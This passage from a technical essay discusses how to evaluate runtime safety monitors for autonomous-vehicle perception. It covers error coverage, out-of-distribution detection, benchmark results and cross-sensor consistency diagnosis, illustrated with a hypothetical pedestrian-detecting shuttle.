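These are counts of errors rather than pedestrians, so a better network needs more driving to reach them. A detector with one hazardous miss per 1,000 encounters produces 299 misses in about 299,000 encounters, or 30 months of driving for one shuttle. At one miss per 100,000, a single shuttle would need about 250 years. A fleet of 1,000 could do it in three months, but someone would then have to find the 299 misses among 30 million encounters. The misses that the monitor flagged are easy to find, but the others may leave no trace unless a second sensor, a person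 reviewing the recordings or a collision reveals them. An incomplete search overstates coverage, because most of the errors it leaves out are ones the monitor did not flag.

The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure, since almost every encounter provides a correct output. A manufacturer can therefore know precisely how often a monitor raises false alarms while being quite unsure how often it catches real errors.

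Video seems to offer a way out, because at thirty frames a second 299 frames last only ten seconds. But if the detector misses the woman in the padded coat for all ten seconds, the engineer has seen one error 299 times. If the monitor recognises the problem in the first frame, it will probably do so in the others. Statisticians correct for such clustering with an effective sample size, where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ the correlation between them:

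n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 300 missed frames come from four encounters of 75 frames each, and frames within an encounter have a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size is 4.4, only slightly more than the number of encounters.

The same problem affects still images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for a network that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. They considered images of the same runway too similar to split randomly between training and validation, so they kept each runway's images together. Their test set had 2,212 images but only 79 runways. They also made 15 degraded versions of each image, with fog, blur, noise and changes in brightness, which produced more than 33,000 images but no new runways.

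Deliberately degrading images helps with the shortage of errors, as Guerin and colleagues did with smoke and sun flare. But the measured coverage then depends on which disturbances the researchers chose. A contrast check would do well on artificial fog, and engineers could raise its average coverage by adding more foggy images. The check would still miss errors that occur in clear conditions, such as the one involving the woman in the padded coat.

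### A separate estimate for each situation

An average over all scenes can hide a situation in which the monitor hardly works, like the padded coats in the July and January example. Engineers could instead estimate performance separately for each type of scene and weight the results by how often each type occurs.

The method that Herd, Kelly and Trapp published in *CUBICS* in August 2026 divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and counts successes and failures in each. The counts can come from a network that runs in the vehicle without controlling it. If the system cannot identify the situation with certainty, the method splits the observation between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if the system gives rain a probability of 80%, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

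From r successes and s failures, CUBICS calculates an expected success rate E and an uncertainty u. The standard setting adds two imaginary observations, one success and one failure:

E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no data, E is 50% and u is 1. As observations accumulate, E approaches the observed rate and u approaches 0.

Herd and colleagues trained a recent object detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. They then counted how many of the labelled people it found in the validation images:

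| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure is far too high for fog at dawn or dusk, although it looks very precise. With only 22 people in that situation, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 44%. An engineer could respond by collecting more foggy images or by excluding such conditions from the operational design domain.

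CUBICS can also combine the situations into one overall figure. This was again 65.3%, but its uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled estimate because it accounts for the limited evidence on rare situations and for uncertainty about how often each situation occurs. The separate rows are more useful than this total.

The experiment measured how many people the detector found. Engineers could use the same method to measure how many of the detector's errors a monitor catches, counting each hazardous error as a trial and each timely alarm as a success, but they would have even less data. If the 17 people missed in fog were all independent hazardous errors and a monitor flagged every one, the result would show only that its coverage is at least 84%, with 95% confidence. Flagging all 157 misses on rainy nights would raise that bound to 98%. Only the 1,484 misses in clear daylight would be enough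 to show 99%.

The real number of usable errors would be smaller still. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that they count a distant, mostly hidden pedestrian the same as a close, fully visible one, and that errors may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night. Defining situations more narrowly would help with the clustering but leave less data for each. A method that separates situations only by weather and time of day would still average over differences in clothing, such as padded coats.

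### When a better controller makes the monitor worse

For one controller and monitor on one set of routes, the rate of accidents is the rate at which the controller would cause them multiplied by the share the monitor fails to prevent:

accident rate = controller's accident rate × (1 − coverage)

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, SAFECOMP 2022) tested whether a monitor's coverage can be measured once and still be used as the controller improves. They trained a network to drive a simulated car directly from sensor data and saved five versions during training. The monitor, a conventional program that used lidar to detect obstacles and brake, stayed the same throughout.

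Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. Terrosi and colleagues first let the car drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor running and let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Coverage was the share of crashes it prevented. These are the results for the second and fifth versions:

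| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version drove better than the second, but the monitor was less effective with it. In heavy vehicle traffic, the fifth version caused 26% fewer crashes than the second without the monitor, but 18% more with it. Averaged over all traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 per kilometre for the second version to 0.174 for the fifth. An engineer who assumed that coverage had stayed at the second version's level would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

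This probably happened because training removed many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented. In the pedestrian example, suppose retraining eliminates 800 of the 900 misses that the monitor flagged and none of the other 100. Coverage falls from 90% to 50%, but the number of unflagged misses stays at 100, so the shuttle is no more dangerous than before. It becomes more dangerous only if retraining also introduces new errors that the monitor overlooks, as seems to have happened in the simulation. A manufacturer comparing two versions should therefore look at the residual error rate first.

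Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. They followed only one training run, and their car was so immature that it crashed every few kilometres, which gave them enough crashes to count. Their set-up also could not show crashes caused by unnecessary braking. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1% of time steps. At ten steps a second, that would mean a false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds if they were evenly spread.

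A more accurate network can be easier to monitor. Henriksson found that detectors of unfamiliar images worked better as the image classifier they relied on became more accurate, until it began to overfit, or fit its training images too closely. His detectors used the classifier's own outputs, so they could benefit from its training, whereas the lidar monitor could not. He also measured how well they separated familiar from unfamiliar images, not how many accidents they prevented. The two results are compatible, but neither lets an engineer predict how the next round of training will affect a particular monitor.

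Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the network and the monitor together after every change to the network. For the shuttle, that could mean finding another 299 hazardous errors after each retraining. Recordings of the old detector's errors would help only partly. The new version will handle many of those scenes correctly, so those scenes will no longer test the monitor, and the new version may fail in scenes that were not recorded.

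## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that differs from the network's training data. A detector of such inputs can be built from that data alone, without recorded examples of the network's errors. The shuttle's developers could therefore hope that a padded coat would trigger an alarm, because their summer pictures contained none.

### Score, threshold and alarm

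An OOD detector gives each camera picture a score that is meant to be higher the less the picture resembles the training data. Before release, engineers compute the same score for held-out pictures, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. They then choose a threshold that, for example, 99% of the held-out pictures score below. On the road, any picture that scores above the threshold triggers an alarm.

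This procedure sets the false-alarm rate for familiar pictures at 1%. At thirty pictures a second, that is one false alarm every 3.3 seconds on average, so the shuttle would need a much higher threshold or a rule that raises the alarm only when many pictures in a row exceed it. The engineers cannot set the detection rate the same way, because it depends on what share of pictures of winter coats exceed the threshold, and they have no such pictures.

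### Scores from the network's own output

The simplest score uses the network's confidence. A network that classifies objects produces a raw number z, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the highest of them:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

maximum softmax probability = max_k p_k

Here a low value suggests an unfamiliar input, so the alarm sounds below the threshold. Suppose the logits are 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "post". The maximum softmax probability is 93.6%. With logits of 2, −1 and −2 it is also 93.6%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score also reflects their overall level:

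energy score = ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

It is 4.07 in the first case and 2.07 in the second, so an alarm threshold of 3 would separate them.

A network's high confidence is poor evidence that an input resembles its training data. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability above 95%. Dividing the logits by a constant called the temperature can make the softmax probabilities less extreme. With a temperature of 3 and a threshold of 60%, the network rejected much of the clothing without losing performance on digits. A method called ODIN also changes the picture slightly to raise the highest probability, on the theory that this probability rises more for pictures like those in the training data.

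### Distances from the training data

Other scores use a network's features, the values it computes in its last layers before the logits. With a single feature, engineers could count how many standard deviations it lies from its average on the training data. With several, they also need to know how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account, where h is the list of features, μ_c their average for class c and Σ their covariance matrix:

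M = min_c √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A picture with the values 2 and 2 has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, while one with the values 2 and −2 has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself.

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class form a single bell-shaped cloud. The nearest-neighbour score drops this assumption and uses the distance to the closest training example h_i:

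d = min_i ‖h − h_i‖

Storing and searching millions of examples is slow, so PixOOD, a method that scores small patches of a picture, condenses the training data into 1,000 typical examples per class (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, 2026). It scores each patch by combining the distance to the nearest typical example with the logit for that class.

### Reconstruction, disagreement and p-values

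An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. If trained only on familiar pictures, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the copy serves as the score. According to de Martino and colleagues, such methods tend to raise false alarms on complex or repetitive textures.

An ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately for the same task. Disagreement between them suggests that the training data did not settle how to treat the picture. With H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

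disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If two networks both put the chance of a pedestrian at 50%, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's own prediction. The disagreement, which is the difference between the two entropies, is 0, and the picture may be ambiguous. If one network gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. An ensemble multiplies the computing load, and it also has a conceptual flaw that Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). Disagreement shrinks as the amount of familiar training data grows, but unfamiliar inputs do not become rarer.

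Conformal p-values are a way of setting the threshold, and they work with any of these scores. With n held-out pictures and a score that rises with unfamiliarity:

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 held-out pictures score at least as high as the new one, p is 0.005. An alarm at p ≤ 0.01 has a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, even if the score is crude. This guarantee holds only if a familiar new picture and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Successive video frames violate this condition. The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar pictures the detector misses.

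### AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% detection

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) equivalently defines it as the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

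The other common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95). Researchers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar test inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs that also trigger an alarm. A detector can look much better by one measure than by the other. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which ODIN reached an AUROC of 87.4% but an FPR95 of 55.8%, which means that a vehicle using that detector at that threshold would reject more than half of its familiar images.

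Some papers define FPR95 the other way round. Li and colleagues, for example, set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and count the unfamiliar ones that are also accepted. Neither definition exactly describes a vehicle in service. Engineers need unfamiliar pictures to set the threshold under the first definition, and results under the second apply only to the unfamiliar pictures in the test.

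### Traffic signs and street scenes

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors on 79 data sets and concluded that they were no more accurate than a random one, with no statistically significant difference between them. One monitor used reconstruction error and another used ODIN. The third, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the feature values seen in training and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside them. The data sets mixed familiar pictures of traffic signs or everyday objects with new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, weather effects and adversarial attacks (small changes designed to fool a network).

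With German traffic signs as the familiar images and Belgian signs as the new ones, Outside-the-Box flagged about 90% of the new signs but also 61% of the familiar ones. ODIN flagged all of the new signs and 99% of the familiar ones. Its threshold was a probability of 0.0237, barely above the 0.0233 that each of the 43 classes would receive if all were equally likely, so a slightly different threshold could have changed the result completely. The reconstruction monitor flagged 71% of signs in heavy snow without any false alarms, but in the heavy fog test it flagged 93% of the familiar signs. Those familiar signs had no fog on them, so the false alarms are more likely due to the monitor's settings than to the weather.

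The classifier was also tiny by current standards, with about 100,000 parameters, and each picture showed a single object. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about current driving networks, but it is a good reason to distrust any monitor with a threshold tested on only one kind of disturbance.

A later study of real street scenes, *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024), used three networks that assign every pixel to a class such as road or person. Other researchers had trained the networks on Cityscapes, a collection of pictures mostly from German cities. For each class, the study calculated the average and covariance of each network's outputs on correctly classified pixels. It then rejected pixels whose Mahalanobis distance from the predicted class was too large. It calculated this distance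 from the 19 class outputs rather than from hidden features.

The researchers set two example requirements, a risk of at most 15% (an overlap with the correct labels of at least 85%) and a coverage of at least 50% of the pixels. The network that coped best with other data sets achieved these results:

| Test pictures | Overlap before rejection | AUROC | Pixels kept at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
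| Cityscapes, other cities | 81.0% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 74.7% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 68.8% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57.5% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57.3% | 0.69 | 0.1% |

The score became less reliable where the network made more errors. On American streets, the system would have had to accept a risk of 28.6% to keep half of its pixels. With one of the other networks, stricter rejection sometimes increased the risk because it removed correct pixels first.

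Unfamiliar streets explain only part of this decline. Some BDD100K cameras point in a different direction, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely, so a reasonable output can count as an error. However, the researchers chose the thresholds separately for each picture, which a moving vehicle could not do, so results on the road would probably be worse.

### Current results on roads and railways

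Detectors of unknown objects have improved greatly since then. Researchers now often test them on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark with one track for unusual objects anywhere in the scene and another for small obstacles on the road. On the first track, *LARAD* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 2.51%, close to the 1.98% of the best method in its comparison. It also reports an average precision of 96.6%, which summarises how many flagged pixels belong to unknown objects. *LARAD* uses the layout of the scene to spot what does not belong, so it is less likely to detect very small, isolated obstacles.

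Most such benchmarks count only pixels on or near the road. De Martino and colleagues tested how much this matters with Lost and Found, a set of street scenes with small obstacles. They first scored only the road region and then the whole picture, using the same detector:

| Pixels counted | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Road region | 87.5% | 1.8% |
| Whole picture | 0.2% | 70.5% |

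The standard test excludes buildings, vegetation and sky, which produced huge numbers of false alarms. A shuttle could ignore these areas too, but it would then depend on another component to find the road correctly. Even the 1.8% false-alarm rate on the road is hard to interpret. If the road fills a third of a two-million-pixel image, about 12,000 road pixels exceed the threshold in each frame, and whether the shuttle brakes depends on how other software groups them into objects.

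For railways, de Martino and colleagues used 1,800 real scenes with artificial obstacles and evaluated every pixel. The best FPR95 was 29.8%. At the lower resolution intended for vehicles, the better of two versions had an FPR95 of 37.4%. Speed is no longer the main problem, since this version processed 75 images a second on a small computer designed for machines such as robots.

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text, offer broader knowledge than a network trained only on street scenes. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a method that uses one such model, CLIP, and needs no retraining. The method reaches an FPR95 of 2.89% on the same track as *LARAD*. *ALOOD* (2026) applies CLIP's text knowledge to lidar data to find unknown objects. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within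 the Operational Design Domain*, use vision-language models to recognise the conditions that define an operational design domain. They found that a prompt with exact definitions and step-by-step reasoning worked best.

Vision-language models may need more than general knowledge to work as safety monitors. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested two of them as monitors of planned trajectories in a driving simulator. On their own, they flagged only 4.6% and 39.1% of the unsafe cases. After the researchers added a learned score and a conformal threshold, the figures rose to 89.6% and 88.4% in scenarios the monitor had not seen. The paper acknowledges that its video frames are correlated and that the new scenarios differ from those used for calibration, so these measured rates are not guaranteed. The method also loses the main advantage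 of OOD detection because it requires examples labelled as safe or unsafe.

Vision-language models are also starting to be used for driving. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews models that turn images and language directly into driving actions. It finds that methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs during operation exist, but current evaluations of these models do not include them.

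### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that instead of detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, a monitor should reject wrong outputs, whether or not the input is familiar. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly. One of their objections to OOD detection is that nobody can say exactly which inputs are unfamiliar. When they brightened a set of test photographs, accuracy fell by about 13%, but the network still classified more than 80% correctly. It is unclear whether the brightened photographs are OOD, but anyone with the labels can identify the errors.

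Their experiments combined 27 data sets with two networks, which gave 54 scenarios. A third of the data sets contained new classes, a third contained blurred, brightened or pixelated pictures, and a third contained adversarial attacks. The researchers simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector using the known answers. In most scenarios with new classes, even this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar pictures. In the other scenarios, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

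A perfect OOD detector would catch a much smaller share of the network's errors on a road where unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures are unfamiliar and the network gets all of them wrong, along with 5% of the other 990. The detector would catch 10 of about 60 errors, or 17%.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that they ranked differently at catching errors than at finding unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unfamiliar inputs. Leaving misclassified training pictures out of the data used to draw its boxes raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with precision unchanged at 68%.

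Li and colleagues go further and argue that most OOD detectors cannot reliably find even unfamiliar inputs, because a network learns only the features it needs to tell its own classes apart. Li's team trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, little better than chance. The shuttle's detector could likewise represent a padded coat with features similar to those of a post.

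Larger networks reduce this problem only slowly. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the features of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which a real monitor could not do. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still more than five percentage points below perfect on a difficult test. Training with examples of unfamiliar pictures also made a network over 10% less accurate on pictures with harmless changes in appearance, which a vehicle should be able to handle.

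Supporters of OOD detection can reply that the network's errors can be measured only on scenes that someone has recorded and labelled. If no recording contains freezing fog, nobody can measure how many of the network's errors a monitor would catch there, but the monitor might still recognise that the picture is unusual. Henriksson and colleagues (2022) treat driving in surroundings too different from the training data as a major hazard, and argue that following ISO 21448 should lead to a safety requirement for such a monitor. Rejecting the output is always justified when the object belongs to a class the network has never learned, because the network cannot name it correctly.

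The disagreement is about how researchers evaluate OOD methods. Guérin and colleagues accept that most existing methods can also serve as error detectors, and they recommend including unfamiliar images in the tests. Their criticism of current evaluations is persuasive, because a high AUROC for detecting images from other data sets doesn't measure how many missed pedestrians a monitor would catch.

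### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues combined both approaches in their 2026 study of runway detection, and added a check of the operating conditions. Their three monitors work one after another:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits, such as a roll angle of at most 10 degrees.
- The OOD monitor measures each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejects values that are extreme compared with the training pictures.
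- The model-scope monitor is a version of Outside-the-Box. It checks the network's last internal values against boxes drawn around those of correct detections.

The network made errors on 20.2% of the 2,212 ordinary test pictures. Dario and colleagues report that the three monitors together caught about half of these errors, but also rejected correct outputs on 31% of all pictures. Each monitor caught errors that the others missed, so the combined safety gain was nearly the sum of the individual gains.

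Dividing their results by the number of wrong and correct outputs gives a less favourable picture. Together, the monitors rejected 48% of the wrong outputs and 39% of the correct ones, so they were only somewhat better than rejecting pictures at random. The same calculation for the OOD and model-scope monitors shows where each one is useful:

| Pictures | Network errors | OOD monitor: wrong / correct outputs rejected | Model-scope monitor: wrong / correct outputs rejected |
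|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The OOD monitor detected fog and noise but could not separate the foggy images the network would get wrong from the rest. This hardly mattered in heavy noise, where most outputs were wrong and rejecting everything was sensible. The model-scope monitor performed badly in heavy noise, rejecting correct outputs far more often than wrong ones. In the other conditions it was more selective than the OOD monitor, although it still missed most errors.

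These results support the defenders' case for conditions that affect the whole image. For example, the shuttle could stop relying on a camera when an alarm detects heavy noise. But the OOD monitor would probably miss the woman in the padded coat, as a contrast check would. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use, though they deliberately used simple monitors and better ones might do more.

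### The limits of learning from familiar data alone

Better engineering cannot remove every weakness in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, because a finite set of training images never fully defines the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn OOD detection for all possible combinations of the two. The task is clearly impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look identical, but they proved that it can also be impossible when the two never overlap.

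Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out which further assumptions help. They distinguish two kinds of success. In the stronger, a number of training samples that can be stated in advance is enough to reach a given accuracy in every permitted case. In the weaker, the algorithm reaches that accuracy given enough samples, but no fixed number is enough for every case.

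| Assumption | Weaker success | Stronger success |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and the probability density of one kind changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size |
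| They never overlap, and familiar inputs have a continuous distribution over a region without dents or holes | Yes | No, even with limited size |

The easiest assumption to picture is a gap, meaning that unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a distance τ from familiar ones. A detector can then safely accept everything within τ of a training sample and reject the rest. It will reject many familiar inputs at first, but fewer as training samples fill the familiar region. Filling that region can take an enormous number of samples, however. Dividing each of ten features into ten intervals produces ten billion cells, and networks often have hundreds of features.

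Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and common benchmarks happen to have convenient properties. A cow on a railway track is far from anything in the training data, but a padded coat might differ only slightly from a raincoat that the shuttle's developers photographed in September. The developers therefore cannot count on a gap between new inputs and the training data. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere and that different situations need different algorithms.

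## Cross-checking perception outputs and locating the faulty module

Consistency checks compare the detector's output with other information available to the shuttle, such as the output of another sensor, so they do not need a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A lidar measures the distance to the woman in the padded coat even if the September photographs included no such coats. If a lidar-based detector reports a person 15 metres ahead and the camera-based detector reports nothing, at least one of them is wrong.

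| Check | An error it catches | An error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between sensors | The lidar's detector finds the woman in the coat, but the camera's does not | No detector finds a person lying in the road |
| Continuity over time | A cyclist vanishes from the list in the middle of a crossing | The woman never appears on the list |
| Physical plausibility | A pedestrian's position jumps three metres between frames, a speed of 90 m/s | The detector places her one metre too far left in every frame |
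| Comparison with a map | The detector does not report a traffic light that the map shows | The detector misses a pedestrian, since maps show only permanent objects |

Such checks also work for the vehicle's own position. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) gives the example of a satellite positioning reading that places the vehicle in water on the map. Similarly, a vehicle's braking power is limited, so an acceleration reading beyond that limit points to a faulty motion sensor.

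Continuity checks can be written as precise rules. One rule requires an object classified as a cyclist with a probability above 70% to keep that label, with a probability above 60%, for the next five frames. The rule needs exceptions, because a cyclist who rides behind a parked bus should disappear from the detections.

### Comparing camera and lidar

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) presents a monitor that checks whether a camera and a lidar agree. The monitor calculates a region of interest from the vehicle's speed, steering angle and dimensions, and ignores objects outside it. It also drops outdated detections, because the two sensors run at different rates. It then compares the remaining objects from each sensor by class, distance, width and height, using tolerances from a hazard analysis. If even one object has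 no match, the monitor classifies the two sensors' object lists as inconsistent.

The monitor was tested on a one-eighth scale model car in three static scenes. It reported an inconsistency when only the lidar's detector found a wooden dummy inside the region. It reported none when the dummy stood outside the region, or when both detectors found a traffic light. These results confirm the logic but do not provide error coverage or a false-alarm rate.

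Both channels used the same type of neural network and took their distances from the lidar. If both lists are empty, the monitor reports agreement, so it raises no alarm for a pedestrian both networks miss.

### Comparing the output with a reference

In *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* (General Motors; Prognostics and Health Management Society, 2020), Hu compares the detector's list of objects with a reference list of what should be in view. The reference could come from a detailed map, other vehicles or objects that report their own position.

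For each reference object, the method finds the best-matching detection. It multiplies the overlap of the two boxes by a similarity between their classes, such as 0.9 for a car and a truck. The false-negative rate of a frame is the average shortfall from a perfect score of 1. In one frame with five objects in view, the detector found only a car, with an overlap of 0.73:

false-negative rate = (4 × 1 + 0.27) / 5 = 0.85

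Hu also separates the network's errors from faults in the flow of data. An image with no variation indicates missing data, two identical consecutive frames indicate a frozen input, and an unusually long processing time indicates a timing fault. If data are missing or frozen, the software skips the comparison with the references because the result would be meaningless.

The method identified the right cause for each type of fault that Hu introduced. For example, it reported a timing fault when one frame took 1.38 seconds instead of the usual 0.49. But the test had only 50 frames, and Hu tuned the thresholds on test samples. The references were also better than a shuttle is likely to have, because they came from hand-labelled recordings. Even so, in one frame the detector reported a potted plant that was not in the references. The method counted this as an error, but if the plant was there,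 the reference was wrong.

The shuttle could store the traffic lights and signs on its loop as references. For pedestrians, it would need information from other vehicles or roadside sensors.

### Which module is wrong?

A disagreement between camera and lidar does not show which to trust. In 1967, Preparata, Metze and Chien addressed a similar problem in computers with several processors by proposing a model in which the processors test one another. Antonante and colleagues adapted this model to perception.

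In the original model, all processors perform the same computation. A working processor always judges the others correctly, but a faulty one can give any verdict, so it may approve another faulty processor. A separate program collects the verdicts and works out which processors are faulty. The diagnosability number, t, is the largest number of simultaneous faults that this program can always identify with certainty. A system of n processors can identify t faults exactly when it meets three conditions:

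- n is at least 2t + 1.
- At least t other processors test each processor.
- For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p processors tests more than p processors outside the group.

Suppose five processors form a ring and each tests the next. The first condition would allow two faults, but each processor has only one tester, so the diagnosability number is 1.

Perception modules perform different tasks, so the adapted version replaces the verdicts with consistency tests. It also broadens "fault" to include functional insufficiencies.

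### Three detectors and one pedestrian

Suppose the shuttle has separate detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and one pedestrian stands in view of all three. Each test compares two lists and fails if they differ.

| Who misses the pedestrian | Camera–lidar test | Camera–radar test | Lidar–radar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | pass | pass | pass |
| Camera | fail | fail | pass |
| Lidar | fail | pass | fail |
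| Radar | pass | fail | fail |
| Camera and lidar | pass | fail | fail |
| All three | pass | pass | pass |

If at most one detector is wrong, every case produces a different pattern. But a miss by both the camera and lidar produces the same pattern as a miss by the radar alone, so the diagnosability number is 1. With only two detectors it would be 0, and identifying two faults would take at least five detectors.

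Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, propose an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the test results. If a shuttle's radar detects a pedestrian but its camera and lidar both miss her, the algorithm wrongly diagnoses a fault in the radar, because one fault is a smaller explanation than two. This mistake is harmless if the shuttle brakes whenever a test fails. But if the shuttle discards the output of the module diagnosed as faulty, it loses its only detection of the pedestrian.

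A larger system is not necessarily easier to diagnose. The 2020 paper describes a localisation system with eleven modules and a diagnosability number of only 1. For the system's three fastest modules, adding tests that link three successive snapshots raised the number from 1 to 3. However, a module that is wrong in all three snapshots counts as three faults, so the guarantee covers only one such module.

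### Apollo in a driving simulator

For the 2022 paper, Antonante and colleagues connected the open-source driving system Apollo to a simulator. They monitored Apollo's camera, lidar and radar detectors and the module that fuses their results. Each of the four outputs had three failure modes, which were a missing or invented object, a position error of more than 2.5 metres, and a wrong class. Each module also had one failure mode, making 16 in total. Eighteen tests compared the outputs in pairs every 0.3 seconds. The ten scenarios included an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle.

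Besides the search for the smallest set of faults, they tried a probabilistic method. It learns how likely each test is to detect a given failure (p_d) and how likely it is to fail for no reason (p_a). If the camera is wrong and the lidar is right, the test between them passes with this probability:

P(pass) = (1 − p_d) × (1 − p_a)

With p_d = 0.9 and p_a = 0.05, this is 9.5%. The method then looks for the most probable combination of failures. The researchers also tested two simple rules, and measured how often each approach correctly judged a failure mode and how often it correctly decided whether anything was wrong at all:

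| Method | Correct on each failure mode | Correct on whether anything is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable combination | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Suspect the less reliable module in a failed test | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Suspect every module in a failed test | 84.8% | 89.1% |

An accuracy of 93.3% across 16 failure modes still means about one wrong judgement per snapshot. The probabilistic method had a recall of 67%, so it failed to identify about a third of the failures. A fixed ranking of the sensors did almost as well on the test set, which had only 165 snapshots. The simple rules were clearly better at detecting whether anything was wrong, because the probabilistic method sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. A shuttle that only has to slow down when something is wrong may therefore not need the more complex diagnosis.

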